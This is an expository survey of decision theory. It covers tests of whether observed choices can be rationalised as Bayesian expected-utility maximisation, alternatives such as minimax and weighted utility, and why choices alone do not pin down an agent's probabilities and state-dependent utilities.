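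If the utility function is also unknown, any action frequencies can be rationalised. Doval and colleagues note that we can always choose utilities that make the agent indifferent at the prior between all the actions she takes. Even if we exclude ties, we can choose utilities that make each action strictly best at some posterior, and then use the average of those posteriors, weighted by the action frequencies, as the prior.

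The analyst can refute more if she also learns the true state in each case. According to *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (2015), a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser is someone who could not do better by replacing one action with another every time she took it. Suppose that 30% of the doctor's patients are ill and she treats 60%, which is compatible with the frequency test. Later diagnoses show that 20% of the treated patients were ill and 45% of the untreated ones. Treatment was worth 7.6 per treated patient, and leaving all of those patients untreated would have been worth 8, so the doctor could have done better whatever she learned about them.

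With such data, we can also ask what the agent might have learned. In *Rationalizable learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) try to infer this from her choices, assuming only that those choices were optimal given her information. They can infer more if they add assumptions about how she learns. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) examines one such assumption, that she chooses what to learn but has limited capacity to learn.

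### Judging a sequence of actions

All of these tests use many decisions or valuations. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) ask what we can conclude from one sequence of actions when we know the utilities but not the prior or the information. In their example, a CEO can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. Investing in both returns 4 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. She invests once and then pulls out, losing 1. Never investing would have been better in either state, but she may have received good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

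This excuse cannot apply to every CEO. Suppose a CEO will learn the true state before the second round, which is the most helpful information she could get. If the good state has probability p, investing in the first round is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so she should invest only if p is at least 1/3. When p is 1/3, the state is bad two times in three, and she then pulls out. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that 2/3 is the highest possible probability of investing once and pulling out. If more than two-thirds of a large group of such CEOs do this, they cannot all be maximising expected utility.

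Their general test for a single sequence uses a *deviation rule*, which is like instructions from an adviser who sees what the agent is about to do but not her information. The adviser can replace her actions as she goes along but cannot look ahead to her later choices. A sequence is impossible to rationalise if and only if some deviation rule improves on it in every state and never makes the agent worse off when she would have followed another sequence. No rule meets this condition for the CEO, because an adviser who stops her from making the first investment also stops her when she would have gone on to earn 2.

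Sometimes a rule does exist. Suppose a firm can adopt one of two technologies now, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait, which multiplies the payoff by a discount factor δ below 1. Waiting earns at most 5δ, while choosing now by tossing a coin has an expected payoff of 4, whichever technology is right. So waiting is irrational if δ is below 4/5, whatever the firm might have learned. If δ is at least 4/5, a firm that starts with even odds and expects to learn which technology is right can reasonably wait.

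De Oliveira and Lamba also put an upper limit of 3 − 2/δ on the share of firms that wait and then adopt one particular technology. The limit is about 78% when δ is 0.9. If nearly all the firms made the same choice after waiting, they would have learned too little to justify the delay. They describe this in their introduction as a limit on waiting, but when δ is 0.9, all the firms could wait if they started with even odds and expected to learn which technology was better.

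These results assume that what the agent learns does not depend on what she does. The assumption is false for a CEO who learns a project's prospects only by investing in it. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends the test for a single sequence to cases where information depends on past actions.

When several people learn together, we can rule out some patterns of choice without knowing their utilities, beliefs or information. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers people who share the same changing belief about which of two states holds, but who need different amounts of confidence before they choose x over y. Suppose Ann chooses x and Bob chooses y at one time, and they swap at another. The first pair of choices is possible only if Ann needs less confidence than Bob, and the second only if she needs more. The paper proves that the model excludes only this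 pattern.

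## What a rationalisable plan shows about how the agent decides

If some utility function rationalises a plan, an expected-utility maximiser could have made it, but so could someone who decides in another way, perhaps without using probabilities. Green and Park prove this for the minimax rule, which Savage distinguished from his own theory.

### Choosing by the worst case

The *minimax rule* uses the loss ℓ(a, w) of each action in each state. The loss can be utility with its sign reversed, −u(a, w). It can also be *regret*, which is how far the action falls short of the best one for that state:

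ℓ(a, w) = max u(a′, w) − u(a, w), taking the maximum over all actions a′.

At evidential state x, the agent finds each action's largest loss and takes the action for which this is smallest:

L(a | x) = max ℓ(a, w), taking the maximum over the states w that x leaves open.

Evidence affects this agent's choice only if it rules out a possibility. In the medical test, neither result rules out illness or health, so a minimax doctor would treat every patient, whatever the result.

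A minimax agent with a single best action at every point cannot have the odd opera-goer's plan. Suppose that home has a smaller worst loss than the opera after each announcement. Before the announcement, an action's worst loss is the larger of its worst losses after the two announcements. The opera's worst loss is larger than home's after whichever announcement is worse for home, so home is also better before the announcement. The argument is the same as for expected utility, with a maximum in place of an average. The agent's plan therefore satisfies immediate-dominance consistency, and some utility function rationalises it on an evidence tree. For endless observation, Green and Park relied on their two faulty theorems, but Borhani and Green's later proof covers these single-action plans.

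Gilboa and Samuelson's manager, who chooses between three investments, can serve as an example. Suppose that she will learn which effect global warming has, but may have to invest before then. Under the minimax rule, she would choose the safe investment now and the better risky one once she knows. No probability makes the safe investment best at her original values, so an expected-utility maximiser with this plan must have different utilities. It is enough to lower the 0 to −1:

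| Investment | Original utilities in the two cases | Worst case | New utilities in the two cases | Average, with probability 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 0 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 |

Minimising the largest possible regret leads to the same plan, since the safe investment's regret is at most 0.6 and each of the others can have a regret of 1.

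Giving the managers partial evidence lets us tell the two kinds apart only if we know their utilities. With the new utilities, the expected-utility manager switches to the first investment when the probability of the first case rises above 0.7, while the minimax manager waits until she is certain. If we don't know the utilities, we can always explain the waiting as expected-utility maximisation by lowering the −1 further. For example, if she still chooses the safe investment at a probability of 0.99, any value below −59 explains her choice.

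The same repair, replacing each loss ℓ(a, w) by the utility −exp(kℓ(a, w)), works for every finite minimax plan with a single best action at each point. If k is large enough, an action's largest loss outweighs all its smaller ones, however improbable the state where it occurs, so the expected-utility agent makes the same choices as the minimax agent. This works with any prior and any likelihoods that give the same states positive probability. Such a plan therefore passes even the stricter test of the previous section, in which we know the posteriors, and utility cannot depend on the signal. A record of the manager's choices at every probability would distinguish her from an expected-utility maximiser, who must prefer the first investment when almost certain of the first case if she strictly prefers it when certain.

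On a finite tree, the minimax rule can also explain every single-action plan that expected utility can. Green and Park do not discuss this converse, but it follows from the table that Borhani and Green's method gives for the plan opera, home, concert. Let an action's loss be 0 in the rows where it scores 1, and equal to the row's weight where it scores 0. The worst losses are then:

| Evidential state | Opera | Home | Concert |
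|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 | 243 | 81 |
| After announcement 1 | 27 | 0 | 81 |
| After announcement 2 | 3 | 243 | 0 |

The planned action has the smallest worst loss each time. This holds for any such plan, because the planned action can lose only in rows for later evidential states, and those rows have smaller weights than the row in which its rival loses. So if we have only a single-action plan on a finite tree, and may choose any utilities, the plan cannot be evidence for one theory over the other.

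Expected utility maximisation and the minimax rule can allow different plans when the evidence does not form a tree. Suppose an agent bets that two coins match, but would bet that they differ after hearing either "at least one heads" or "at least one tails". She may be maximising expected utility, but she cannot be following the minimax rule with a single best action at each point. Both messages include the case where the coins differ, and counting that case twice can change the sum used in expected utility but not the maximum used in minimax.

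### Ties under the minimax rule

The equivalence breaks down if the agent reports ties. Suppose that actions a and b have these losses:

| Action | After observation 1 | After observation 2 | Worst case at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| b | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A minimax agent reports both actions at the start and after observation 1, but only action *a* after observation 2. An expected-utility maximiser could not do this, because the plan violates dominance-restrictiveness. At the start, the minimax agent ignores action *a*'s smaller loss after observation 2, because the worst case does not occur after that observation.

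Green and Park prove that a minimax plan always satisfies their other two conditions and a weaker version of this one. Under the weaker version, if some action appears in every later report, there must be at least one next observation after which the agent would still report every action she reports now. In the example, that observation is observation 1.

Ties can cause problems even when we record only one action at each point. If this agent happens to pick b at the start and a after observation 1, her record is b, a, a, which is the odd opera-goer's pattern. Green and Park's result therefore requires that the minimax rule itself select a single action, not just that the agent name one. Ties arise easily under this rule because two actions tie whenever their worst outcomes are equally bad.

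### Weighted utility

Chew Soo Hong's weighted utility, which he introduced in 1983, can fail the test without any ties. Chew wanted to depart as little as possible from expected utility while allowing for the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices between gambles that expected utility excludes. His agent gives each outcome an extra weight φ, which is positive and depends on the outcome's utility:

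W(a | x) = Σ P(w | x) φ(u(a, w)) u(a, w) / Σ P(w | x) φ(u(a, w)), summing over states w.

If φ is the same for every outcome, it cancels and leaves expected utility. In Green and Park's example, there are two equally likely states, and the agent will learn which one holds:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | utility 1, weight 1 | utility 3, weight 4 |
| b | utility 2, weight 4 | utility 4, weight 1 |

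Before she learns the state, the equal probabilities cancel:

W(a) = (1 × 1 + 4 × 3) / (1 + 4) = 13/5

W(b) = (4 × 2 + 1 × 4) / (4 + 1) = 12/5

Before learning the state, she would choose a. Once she knows the state, each action has only one possible outcome, and that outcome's weight cancels too. In state 1, a is worth 1 and b is worth 2. In state 2, a is worth 3 and b is worth 4. She would choose b in either state, so her plan is a, b, b, which no utility function can rationalise in the ordinary sense.

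The averaging argument fails because the scores for the two actions use different weights, whereas under expected utility both would use the same probabilities. The weight of 4/5 falls on the better outcome of a but on the worse outcome of b. As the probability of state 1 varies, a is better only between about 0.26 and 0.74, so she chooses b on both sides of this range. The region where she chooses b is therefore not convex, although expected utility would require it to be.

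Green and Park point out that the example survives small changes in the preferences. But the agent begins by choosing action a even though b is better in both states, a weakness they don't mention. A defender of weighted utility could exclude weights that lead to this choice.

That would not be enough to pass the test. Suppose that with probability 1/4 the agent will get to play a game, where she can take a sure prize worth 1 or a gamble that yields 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If she doesn't get to play, she receives nothing if she chose the gamble and a token gift worth 0.001 if she chose the sure prize. Let φ be 10 for nothing and for the gift, and 1 for the two prizes. With these weights, replacing any outcome by a better one always raises the score. The scores are:

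| What she knows | Sure prize | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| She will play | 1 | 0.57 |
| She will not play | 0.001 | 0 |

She would choose the gamble now but the sure prize after either announcement. She fails the test even though neither action is better in every state.

### Passing the test and abandoning a strategy

Minimax plans pass a consistency test because Savage's rule, with loss as negative utility, amounts to maxmin with every possible prior in the set. That set is rectangular, so the strategy that an agent who follows the rule will carry out is always among her best ones beforehand. The cautious agent with Ellsberg's urn, who planned to bet on black and then bet on red, has a smaller set of priors, and Green and Park's result does not cover her.

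Whether her plan passes can depend on a detail unrelated to her change of mind. Suppose that yellow pays 1 whichever colour she bets on, plus a tiny bonus if she bet on one particular colour. She would bet on black before the announcement and on red after "not yellow". If the bonus is for black, she would bet on black after "yellow", and her plan of black, red, black passes. If the bonus is for red, she would bet on red after "yellow", and her plan of black, red, red fails.

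In both versions she abandons the same strategy, which is to bet on black if the ball is not yellow. The test cannot detect this directly, because it uses only the action she would take at each point, not the strategy she would choose in advance. We can rationalise the record black, red, black on its own by supposing that black is worth 3 and red 0 when the ball is yellow, and that red is worth 1 and black 0 otherwise. If yellow has probability 1/3, black is then worth 1 at the start and red 2/3. These utilities fit the record, but they misdescribe an agent who cares about yellow only because of a tiny bonus.

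### One protocol at a time

The minimax rule shows that different ways of deciding can produce the same rationalisable plan. Green considers an agent whose choices are not rationalisable as a whole, although every plan we could observe is rationalisable. He distinguishes a *decision rule*, which assigns actions to every event the agent might learn, from a plan made under one *protocol*, a fixed sequence of questions that each divide the remaining possibilities.

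In Green's example there are four states, which we can number 1 to 4. The agent's choice depends on how many states her evidence leaves open:

| States left open | Action |
|---|---|
| One | An action specific to that state |
| Two | f |
| Three | g |
| Four | f |

No utility function rationalises the whole rule. She prefers f to g if states 2 and 3 are open, but g to f if state 1 is open as well, so a utility function would have to make g better than f in state 1. But she also prefers g to f if states 2, 3 and 4 are open, and f to g if all four are, so the same function would have to make f better than g in state 1.

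The contradiction depends on her choices after both "1, 2 or 3" and "2, 3 or 4". These events overlap without either containing the other, so no single protocol can include both. Her plan passes the consistency test within any single protocol, because the only way to divide an event into parts that all lead to the same action is to split the four states into two pairs. She chooses f after each pair and also at the start.

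We can see what happens by finding utilities for two protocols. In the first, she asks whether the state is 4, and if it isn't, whether it is 1. In the second, she asks about 1 first and then about 4. The numbers below are the advantage of f over g in each state, multiplied by the state's probability:

| Protocol | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about 4 first | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
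| Asks about 1 first | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

In each row, the total is positive over all four states, negative over the three that remain after the first "no", and positive over states 2 and 3. We can complete the utilities by making each state-specific action very good in its own state and very bad in the others. An analyst who watched her under the first protocol would conclude that g suits state 1 better than f does, while one who watched her under the second would conclude the opposite. Each analyst would have a utility function that fitted every choice they saw.

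Green extends the example to larger numbers of states. The contradictions in these rules appear even within events containing only somewhat more than half of the states, but every plan made under a single protocol is still rationalisable.

### Evidence from the laboratory and the field

Green offers this as one possible explanation for why experimenters often find that people violate expected utility, while economists who fit the theory to decisions outside the laboratory tend to find that it works well. Green's main example of a good fit is Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines.

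Professionals usually follow one protocol, so a researcher in the field sees only the choices that belong to it. An experimenter can ask for others, such as the treatment a doctor would choose knowing only whether the patient has "an elevated temperature", and the treatment the doctor would choose knowing only whether the patient has "a high fever". Medical protocols specify which division of temperatures to use, and doctors avoid mixing the two, so a contradiction between the doctor's answers may never affect a decision about a real patient. A good fit in the field also does not show that the same utility function would explain the doctor's choices under another protocol.

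Green shows that this could happen, but he gives no evidence that real people have rules like the one in his example, which depends on whether the number of open states is odd or even. He also accepts that the explanation does not cover every violation. A weighted-utility agent can contradict expected utility within a single protocol, so researchers could in principle observe this outside the laboratory.

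The Monty Hall experiments are also hard to explain in this way. The contestant makes both choices under one protocol, and the plan of treating all the unopened doors as equally good already fails under that protocol. According to Borhani and Green, roughly half of the subjects in early experiments still gave the biased answers after many repetitions. Unfamiliarity with the task may explain some of the initial errors, but it explains the persistent ones less well.

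These experimenters assumed that they knew the subjects' priors and inferred only the posteriors from choices. Borhani and Green suggest observing choices both before and after the evidence, so that neither has to be assumed. Even then, we may not be able to tell from the choices how someone reasons. Suppose a driver with the two-reading fuel gauge would bet that the tank is half full before she looks and after either reading. With the original probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, she would bet this way if she merely ruled out a full tank on reading "Empty", because she would then think the tank was half full with probability 4/7. A careful Bayesian with the same prior would give this a probability of only 2/5 and bet on a nearly empty tank. But a careful Bayesian who began with a probability of 0.8 for a half-full tank would also bet on half full every time. Unless we know the driver's prior,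 we cannot tell from her bets whether she has made a mistake.

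## Why a rationalisable plan does not fix the utility function

Suppose we know that an agent maximises expected utility, rather than following the minimax rule or weighted utility. A utility function that rationalises her plan may still not be hers, because many others rationalise the same plan. Borhani and Green acknowledge this in a footnote. Their definition requires only that some beliefs and utilities fit the plan, whereas Bayesian theorists usually also want to show that the utilities are unique apart from their scale and zero point.

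### The cancelled opera

Consider again the opera-goer who would go to the opera now, stay at home after announcement 1 and go to the concert after announcement 2, with each announcement having probability 1/2. Here are two utility functions for her, both small variations on the one we used before:

| Action | First function: after 1, after 2 | Average | Second function: after 1, after 2 | Average |
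|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Home | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Concert | 0.1, 1 | 0.55 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

Both functions rationalise her plan. Now suppose the opera house cancels the performance before she has heard any announcement. With the first function she goes to the concert, and with the second she stays at home. Her plan doesn't help us choose between the functions, because the only action it specifies at that point is going to the opera.

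One reason for the disagreement is that strict inequalities leave some slack. Suppose the planned action is better than every other action by at least m at every evidential state. Then any function v also rationalises the plan if

|v(a, w) − u(a, w)| < m/2 for every action a and state w.

Let m be the smallest margin by which a planned action beats a rival. If we change each value of the utility function by less than m/2, the planned action loses less than m/2 and the rival gains less than m/2, so the planned action still has the higher utility. With the first function, the smallest margin is the opera's lead of 0.15 over the concert at the start, so we can change all six values at once, each by less than 0.075, without changing the plan.

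The plan also does not rank the actions she rejects. U(· | x) must be higher for the planned action than for each alternative, but no inequality is needed between U(a | x) and U(b | x) when she rejects both a and b. On a finite tree, every ranking of the actions she rejects at the start is compatible with her plan. Green and Park's construction gives each of these actions a starting value of −1, but the later steps work with any starting values below that of the planned action.

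We can sometimes infer more if utility does not depend on the signal and we know the posteriors. That is how we ranked drugs a and c before the test for three diseases, when the doctor would have given neither.

### Changes that affect no choice

We can also multiply every utility by a positive number k, and add to each state a number c(w) that is the same for every action:

v(a, w) = k u(a, w) + c(w).

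The expected utility of action a then becomes

k U(a | x) + Σ P(w | x) c(w), summing over states w.

The second term does not depend on a, so every action keeps its place in the ranking at every evidential state.

The rescaling only changes the unit, but the state-only term can matter a good deal to the agent. If we add 2 to each of the first function's utilities after announcement 2, the averages rise to 1.7 for the opera, 1.5 for home and 1.55 for the concert. She makes the same choices as before, including the concert if the opera is cancelled. But she now has a strong reason to hope for announcement 2, whereas before the change an evening at the opera was worth 0.7 whichever announcement came. We cannot find out which announcement she hopes for by watching her choose among the three evenings.

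A medical case shows how much the utility function can change without changing the plan. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) describe a patient by what would happen with a new drug and what would happen without it. Some patients would die either way. We can make these deaths as bad as we like in the doctor's utility function without changing what she prescribes, as long as we make them equally bad with and without the drug.

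### Exchanging probability for utility

So far the prior has stayed at 1/2. But since choices depend only on the products of probability and utility, we can change both together. For any other prior Q that gives every state a positive probability, let

u_Q(a, w) = [P(w) / Q(w)] u(a, w).

To move the opera-goer's prior from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), we multiply her utilities after announcement 1 by 0.5/0.9 and those after announcement 2 by 0.5/0.1. The first function becomes:

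| Action | After 1 | After 2 | Average, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| Home | 0.56 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Concert | 0.06 | 5 | 0.55 |

The averages are the same as before. For each announcement, all three utilities differ from the earlier ones by the same factor, so the ranking after either announcement is the same too. The two descriptions therefore lead to the same choice from every menu of these actions, at every evidential state, even though one is of a woman who thinks the announcements equally likely and the other is of a woman who is 90% sure of the first but cares much more about how she spends the evening if she is wrong.

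More evidence would not separate them either. Suppose she hears a rumour that is twice as likely if announcement 1 is coming. Bayes' rule doubles the weight of that case relative to the other in both descriptions, so they still agree. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, therefore give up the attempt to separate the two factors. They work with a single value for each action in each state, which corresponds to the product

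V_w(a) = P(w) u(a, w),

and update it by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence. An agent can thus respond to evidence as a Bayesian does without our ever saying what her prior is. Wakker and Zank conclude that the sure-thing principle is more central to Bayesian updating than prior probabilities are.

Sometimes we need to know whether beliefs or utilities explain a choice. Mononen (2025), in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people think that only reckless drivers have accidents, the government should give them better information. If they find the belts uncomfortable, it should have the belts redesigned.

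### How Savage obtains a unique probability

Savage's axioms lead to exactly one probability distribution and to a utility function that is unique apart from its scale and zero point, but they require much more than a plan. The agent must have preferences over every way of attaching consequences to states, there must be infinitely many states, and each consequence must be worth the same in every state.

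We infer the agent's probabilities from her preferences between bets. If she would rather win $100 on event A than on event B, we conclude that she thinks A more likely. Under Savage's postulate P4, her preference must not change if we replace the $100 with another prize. If she doesn't mind whether she wins when A happens or when it doesn't, A has probability 1/2. Savage also assumes that she can divide the states into events as improbable as we like, so comparisons of this kind give every event a numerical probability.

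We can then use events of known probability to measure utility. We set the utility of the best consequence at 1 and the worst at 0. If she is indifferent between some evening and a gamble that gives her the best consequence with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise, that evening has utility 0.7. She ranks all such gambles, including those she would reject, so each consequence has exactly one utility on this scale. A consequence also has the same utility in every state, so we can't add a term that depends only on the state and differs between states, or raise a state's probability and lower its utilities to compensate.

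### Is equal value across states a convention?

That last step is the controversial one. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, accepts that Savage's axioms guarantee a utility function that is the same in every state. But the axioms do not guarantee that this function is the agent's own. If we apply the exchange formula to the function and its prior, we get another prior and a state-dependent utility function that represent the same preferences. No observation of the agent's choices could refute the claim that the first pair is the right one, so Karni calls that claim a convention.

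It is tempting to think that P3 and P4 rule out the second pair. They do not, because they are conditions on preferences, and the preferences have not changed. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, illustrates this with an agent who, for any prizes x and y, is indifferent between "x if E happens, y if it doesn't" and the reverse. Savage would give E a probability of 1/2. We can equally well give it 1/3 and suppose that every prize is worth half as much to her when E fails:

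1/3 u(x) + 2/3 × ½ u(y) = 1/3 u(y) + 2/3 × ½ u(x).

An example that Baccelli takes from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane shows that the probability we attribute to an agent depends on a convention about which prizes have constant value. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if E happens and two dollars if it doesn't. The agent's utility is proportional to dollars, and she gives E a probability of 1/2. If we offer her bets in dollars, she is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if E happens and winning 100 dollars if it doesn't. If we offer them in euros, she is indifferent only when the prize for E is twice as large as the other. An observer who treated the euro as constant in value would conclude that she gives E a probability of 1/3. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency.

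Robert Aumann put the objection to Savage in a letter in 1971. He imagined a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks her chances are no better than 1/2, because he would hardly enjoy the money without her. If money would be worth half as much to him if she died as if she lived, we would infer from his bets that he gives her a 2/3 chance of surviving, when he gives her 1/2.

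Savage replied much as he had about the bathing suit, by describing consequences more fully. Winning $100 and losing one's wife is a different consequence from winning $100 and keeping her. He admitted that this leads to odd language, such as saying that one wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to one's health or reputation. The reply protects the theory, but it requires us to ask the man to rank acts in which his wife dies and he enjoys her company afterwards. If he cannot make sense of these acts, we have no preferences from which to work out his probability.

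The convention does no harm if we only want to predict choices among the same acts, since all the rival pairs of probabilities and utilities yield the same predictions. But it can do harm when the agent can affect what happens. In Karni's example, an insurer who attributes the wrong pair to a client may offer her a new policy that she is willing to buy but that gives her the wrong incentives to take care.

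According to Baccelli, Robert Nau thinks we should treat true probabilities as basic and learn about them from what people tell us, not from their choices. We then have to trust reports that we cannot check against behaviour.

### Adding other choices

Much of the remaining uncertainty about the opera-goer is easier to remove. We can discard one of the two functions by asking whether she would choose home or the concert after a cancellation. We can get her complete ranking of the actions she rejects by asking about every pair of actions at every evidential state, but we still do not know how large the differences are.

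Gambles can fill this gap. After announcement 1, we can look for the probability r at which she is indifferent between the opera and a gamble that gives her home with probability r and the concert otherwise. For the first function,

0.7 = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.1,

so r is 2/3. For the second, it is 0.7. Gambles whose prizes also depend on the announcement would let us compare differences across the two cases. With a rich enough set of options, we can determine the products V_w(a) up to a common scale σ and a constant τ_w for each state:

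W_w(a) = σ V_w(a) + τ_w, with σ > 0.

This is the uniqueness that Wakker and Zank attribute to Debreu's 1960 theorem for finitely many states. Choices among these acts cannot determine anything more. The constants τ_w are the terms that depend only on the state, and since V_w(a) is a product of probability and utility, we can still change one and adjust the other to compensate.

We could also observe one more choice, after she hears the rumour, and this would be enough to tell the two functions apart. Suppose that she doesn't care about the rumour for its own sake, and that after hearing it she gives announcement 1 a probability of 2/3. With the first function, the opera is worth 0.7 and home 0.67, so she still goes to the opera. With the second, home is worth 0.77, so she stays at home.

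Even a complete record of what she would do at every probability would not tell us what she does when the opera is cancelled. If we change home from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.35) in the first function, she still prefers home to the opera exactly when announcement 1 has a probability above 0.7, and the concert to the opera exactly when it has a probability below 1/3. Her record is therefore the same. But at probability 1/2, home is now worth 0.6 and the concert 0.55, so after a cancellation she stays at home instead of going to the concert.

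The opera is better than both alternatives at every probability where home and the concert are close in value. With three or more states, however, the regions of three actions may meet at a single point in the triangle of probabilities. The changes in slope in Green and Osband's theorem must then cancel at that point, which fixes the relative sizes of those changes.

### Comparing and influencing the states

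To learn about the state-only terms, we need to know how the agent compares the states themselves. Suppose we ask the opera-goer whether she would rather have an evening at the opera when announcement 2 has probability 0.9 or when it has probability 0.1. She is indifferent under the first function, but under the version that adds 2 after announcement 2, she prefers the first evening, which is worth 2.5 rather than 0.9.

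Koch and colleagues base their theory on comparisons like this, in which a decision-maker ranks combinations of a policy and a population. They note that such choices can be real, for example when a government has the money to run a programme in only one of two cities. If we know the probabilities in each population, these rankings fix utility apart from scale and zero point. In most problems, however, nobody can choose the probabilities of the states, so we must rely on answers to hypothetical questions. If the decision-maker has to judge the probabilities herself, we must again infer her beliefs as well as her utility.

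In 1961, Jacques Drèze proposed looking for cases where the agent can influence the state. Suppose a patient thinks his probability of a heart attack is 0.4, or 0.2 if he changes his diet. An observer suspects that the first probability is really 0.5. To keep the products of probability and utility the same, she multiplies the patient's utilities by 0.4/0.5 if he has an attack and by 0.6/0.5 if he doesn't. The same factors must also preserve the products when he diets, which requires probabilities of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for an attack and 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 for no attack. These add up to only 0.92, so the first probability can't be 0.5. The same calculation rules out every other value except 0.4.

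This argument tacitly assumes that the diet has no disutility we could adjust to explain his choices, and that his utility for each outcome does not depend on which act he has chosen. If his utility did depend on the act, we could use different factors for each act, and the exchange would work again.

The agent also needs enough kinds of influence. Baccelli gives an example with three states, in which she can bring about any of these distributions:

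| State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

State 3 is three times as likely as state 1 in every row. An observer can therefore claim that she thinks states 1 and 3 equally likely, with rows of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the observer also multiplies her utilities in the three states by 1/2, 1 and 3/2, each product of probability and utility stays the same. Baccelli proves that no such alternative exists if the agent can choose from as many linearly independent distributions as there are states.

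In Karni's model, an agent chooses both an action, such as a diet, and a bet that pays different amounts depending on her health. Actions can be unpleasant in themselves. Karni looks for bets that exactly make up for the direct effect of illness on her well-being. If she holds such a bet, she has no reason to care how a diet changes her chances of illness, so she compares diets only by how unpleasant they are, and the result of a blood test does not change her ranking. We can recognise the bet by this pattern and so learn which payments are equally good for her in sickness and in health. We can then test whether equal sums are equally good for her in both. But the method requires that such bets exist, and perhaps no payment is large enough to make up for a fatal heart attack. It also fails if her actions do not affect the probabilities.

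### Agents with several priors

Drèze thought that influence was the only way to identify an agent's probabilities from her choices, and others have repeated the claim. Baccelli argues that it is wrong if the agent does not maximise expected utility. A maxmin agent's worst prior can differ from act to act even though she has no influence over anything. The mathematics is the same as for a patient whose probabilities depend on the diet he chooses.

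Mononen's example of health insurance shows how the identification works. Suppose a woman considers every probability of injury from 0.2 to 0.6. If her policy leaves her worse off injured than healthy, her worst prior is 0.6, and she will give up as much as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units of utility when healthy for one more unit when injured. If the policy leaves her better off injured, her worst prior is 0.2, and she will give up only 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 units. The amount she will pay for extra cover therefore drops suddenly at the point where she is equally well off in both states. An expected-utility maximiser's choices contain no such drop, so we cannot find that point from them.

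We can put her utilities in the two states on a common scale by finding the drop at several levels of wealth. We can then recover the priors of 0.6 and 0.2 from the rates at which she trades one state against the other. Mononen proves that such identification is possible in a wide class of models exactly when the agent's uncertainty is *full-dimensional*. In a maxmin model, this means that her set of priors has some extent in every direction within the space of probabilities. The same prize does not have to be available in every state. Some of the models in this class also attach a penalty to each prior. In those models, we can identify the probabilities and the differences in utility within each state, but not the state-only terms, because changes in the penalty can offset changes in them.

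Ellsberg's urn does not meet the condition, because the agent is certain of the probability of red and her priors therefore lie on a line inside the triangle. We can raise that probability from 1/3 to 1/2, let the probability of black range from 0 to 1/2, and make a win on red worth 2/3 and any other win 4/3. A bet on red is still worth 1/3, a bet on black 0, a bet on "red or yellow" 1/3 and a bet on "black or yellow" 2/3. So we know what the agent believes about red here only because we told her how many red balls there are.

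Mononen describes the failure under expected utility as a knife-edge case, since a little uncertainty in every direction removes it. Baccelli is less encouraged, because the problem remains for agents who follow expected utility, which most people regard as the standard of rationality. A set of priors inferred from choices may also reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty and not only her beliefs. Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, addresses part of this difficulty with a model that separates imprecise beliefs from tastes, even when the tastes are also imprecise and depend on the state. But in Baccelli's analysis, whether we can discover someone's beliefs from her choices depends on what those beliefs are, and he calls this "an admission of failure" for the method.
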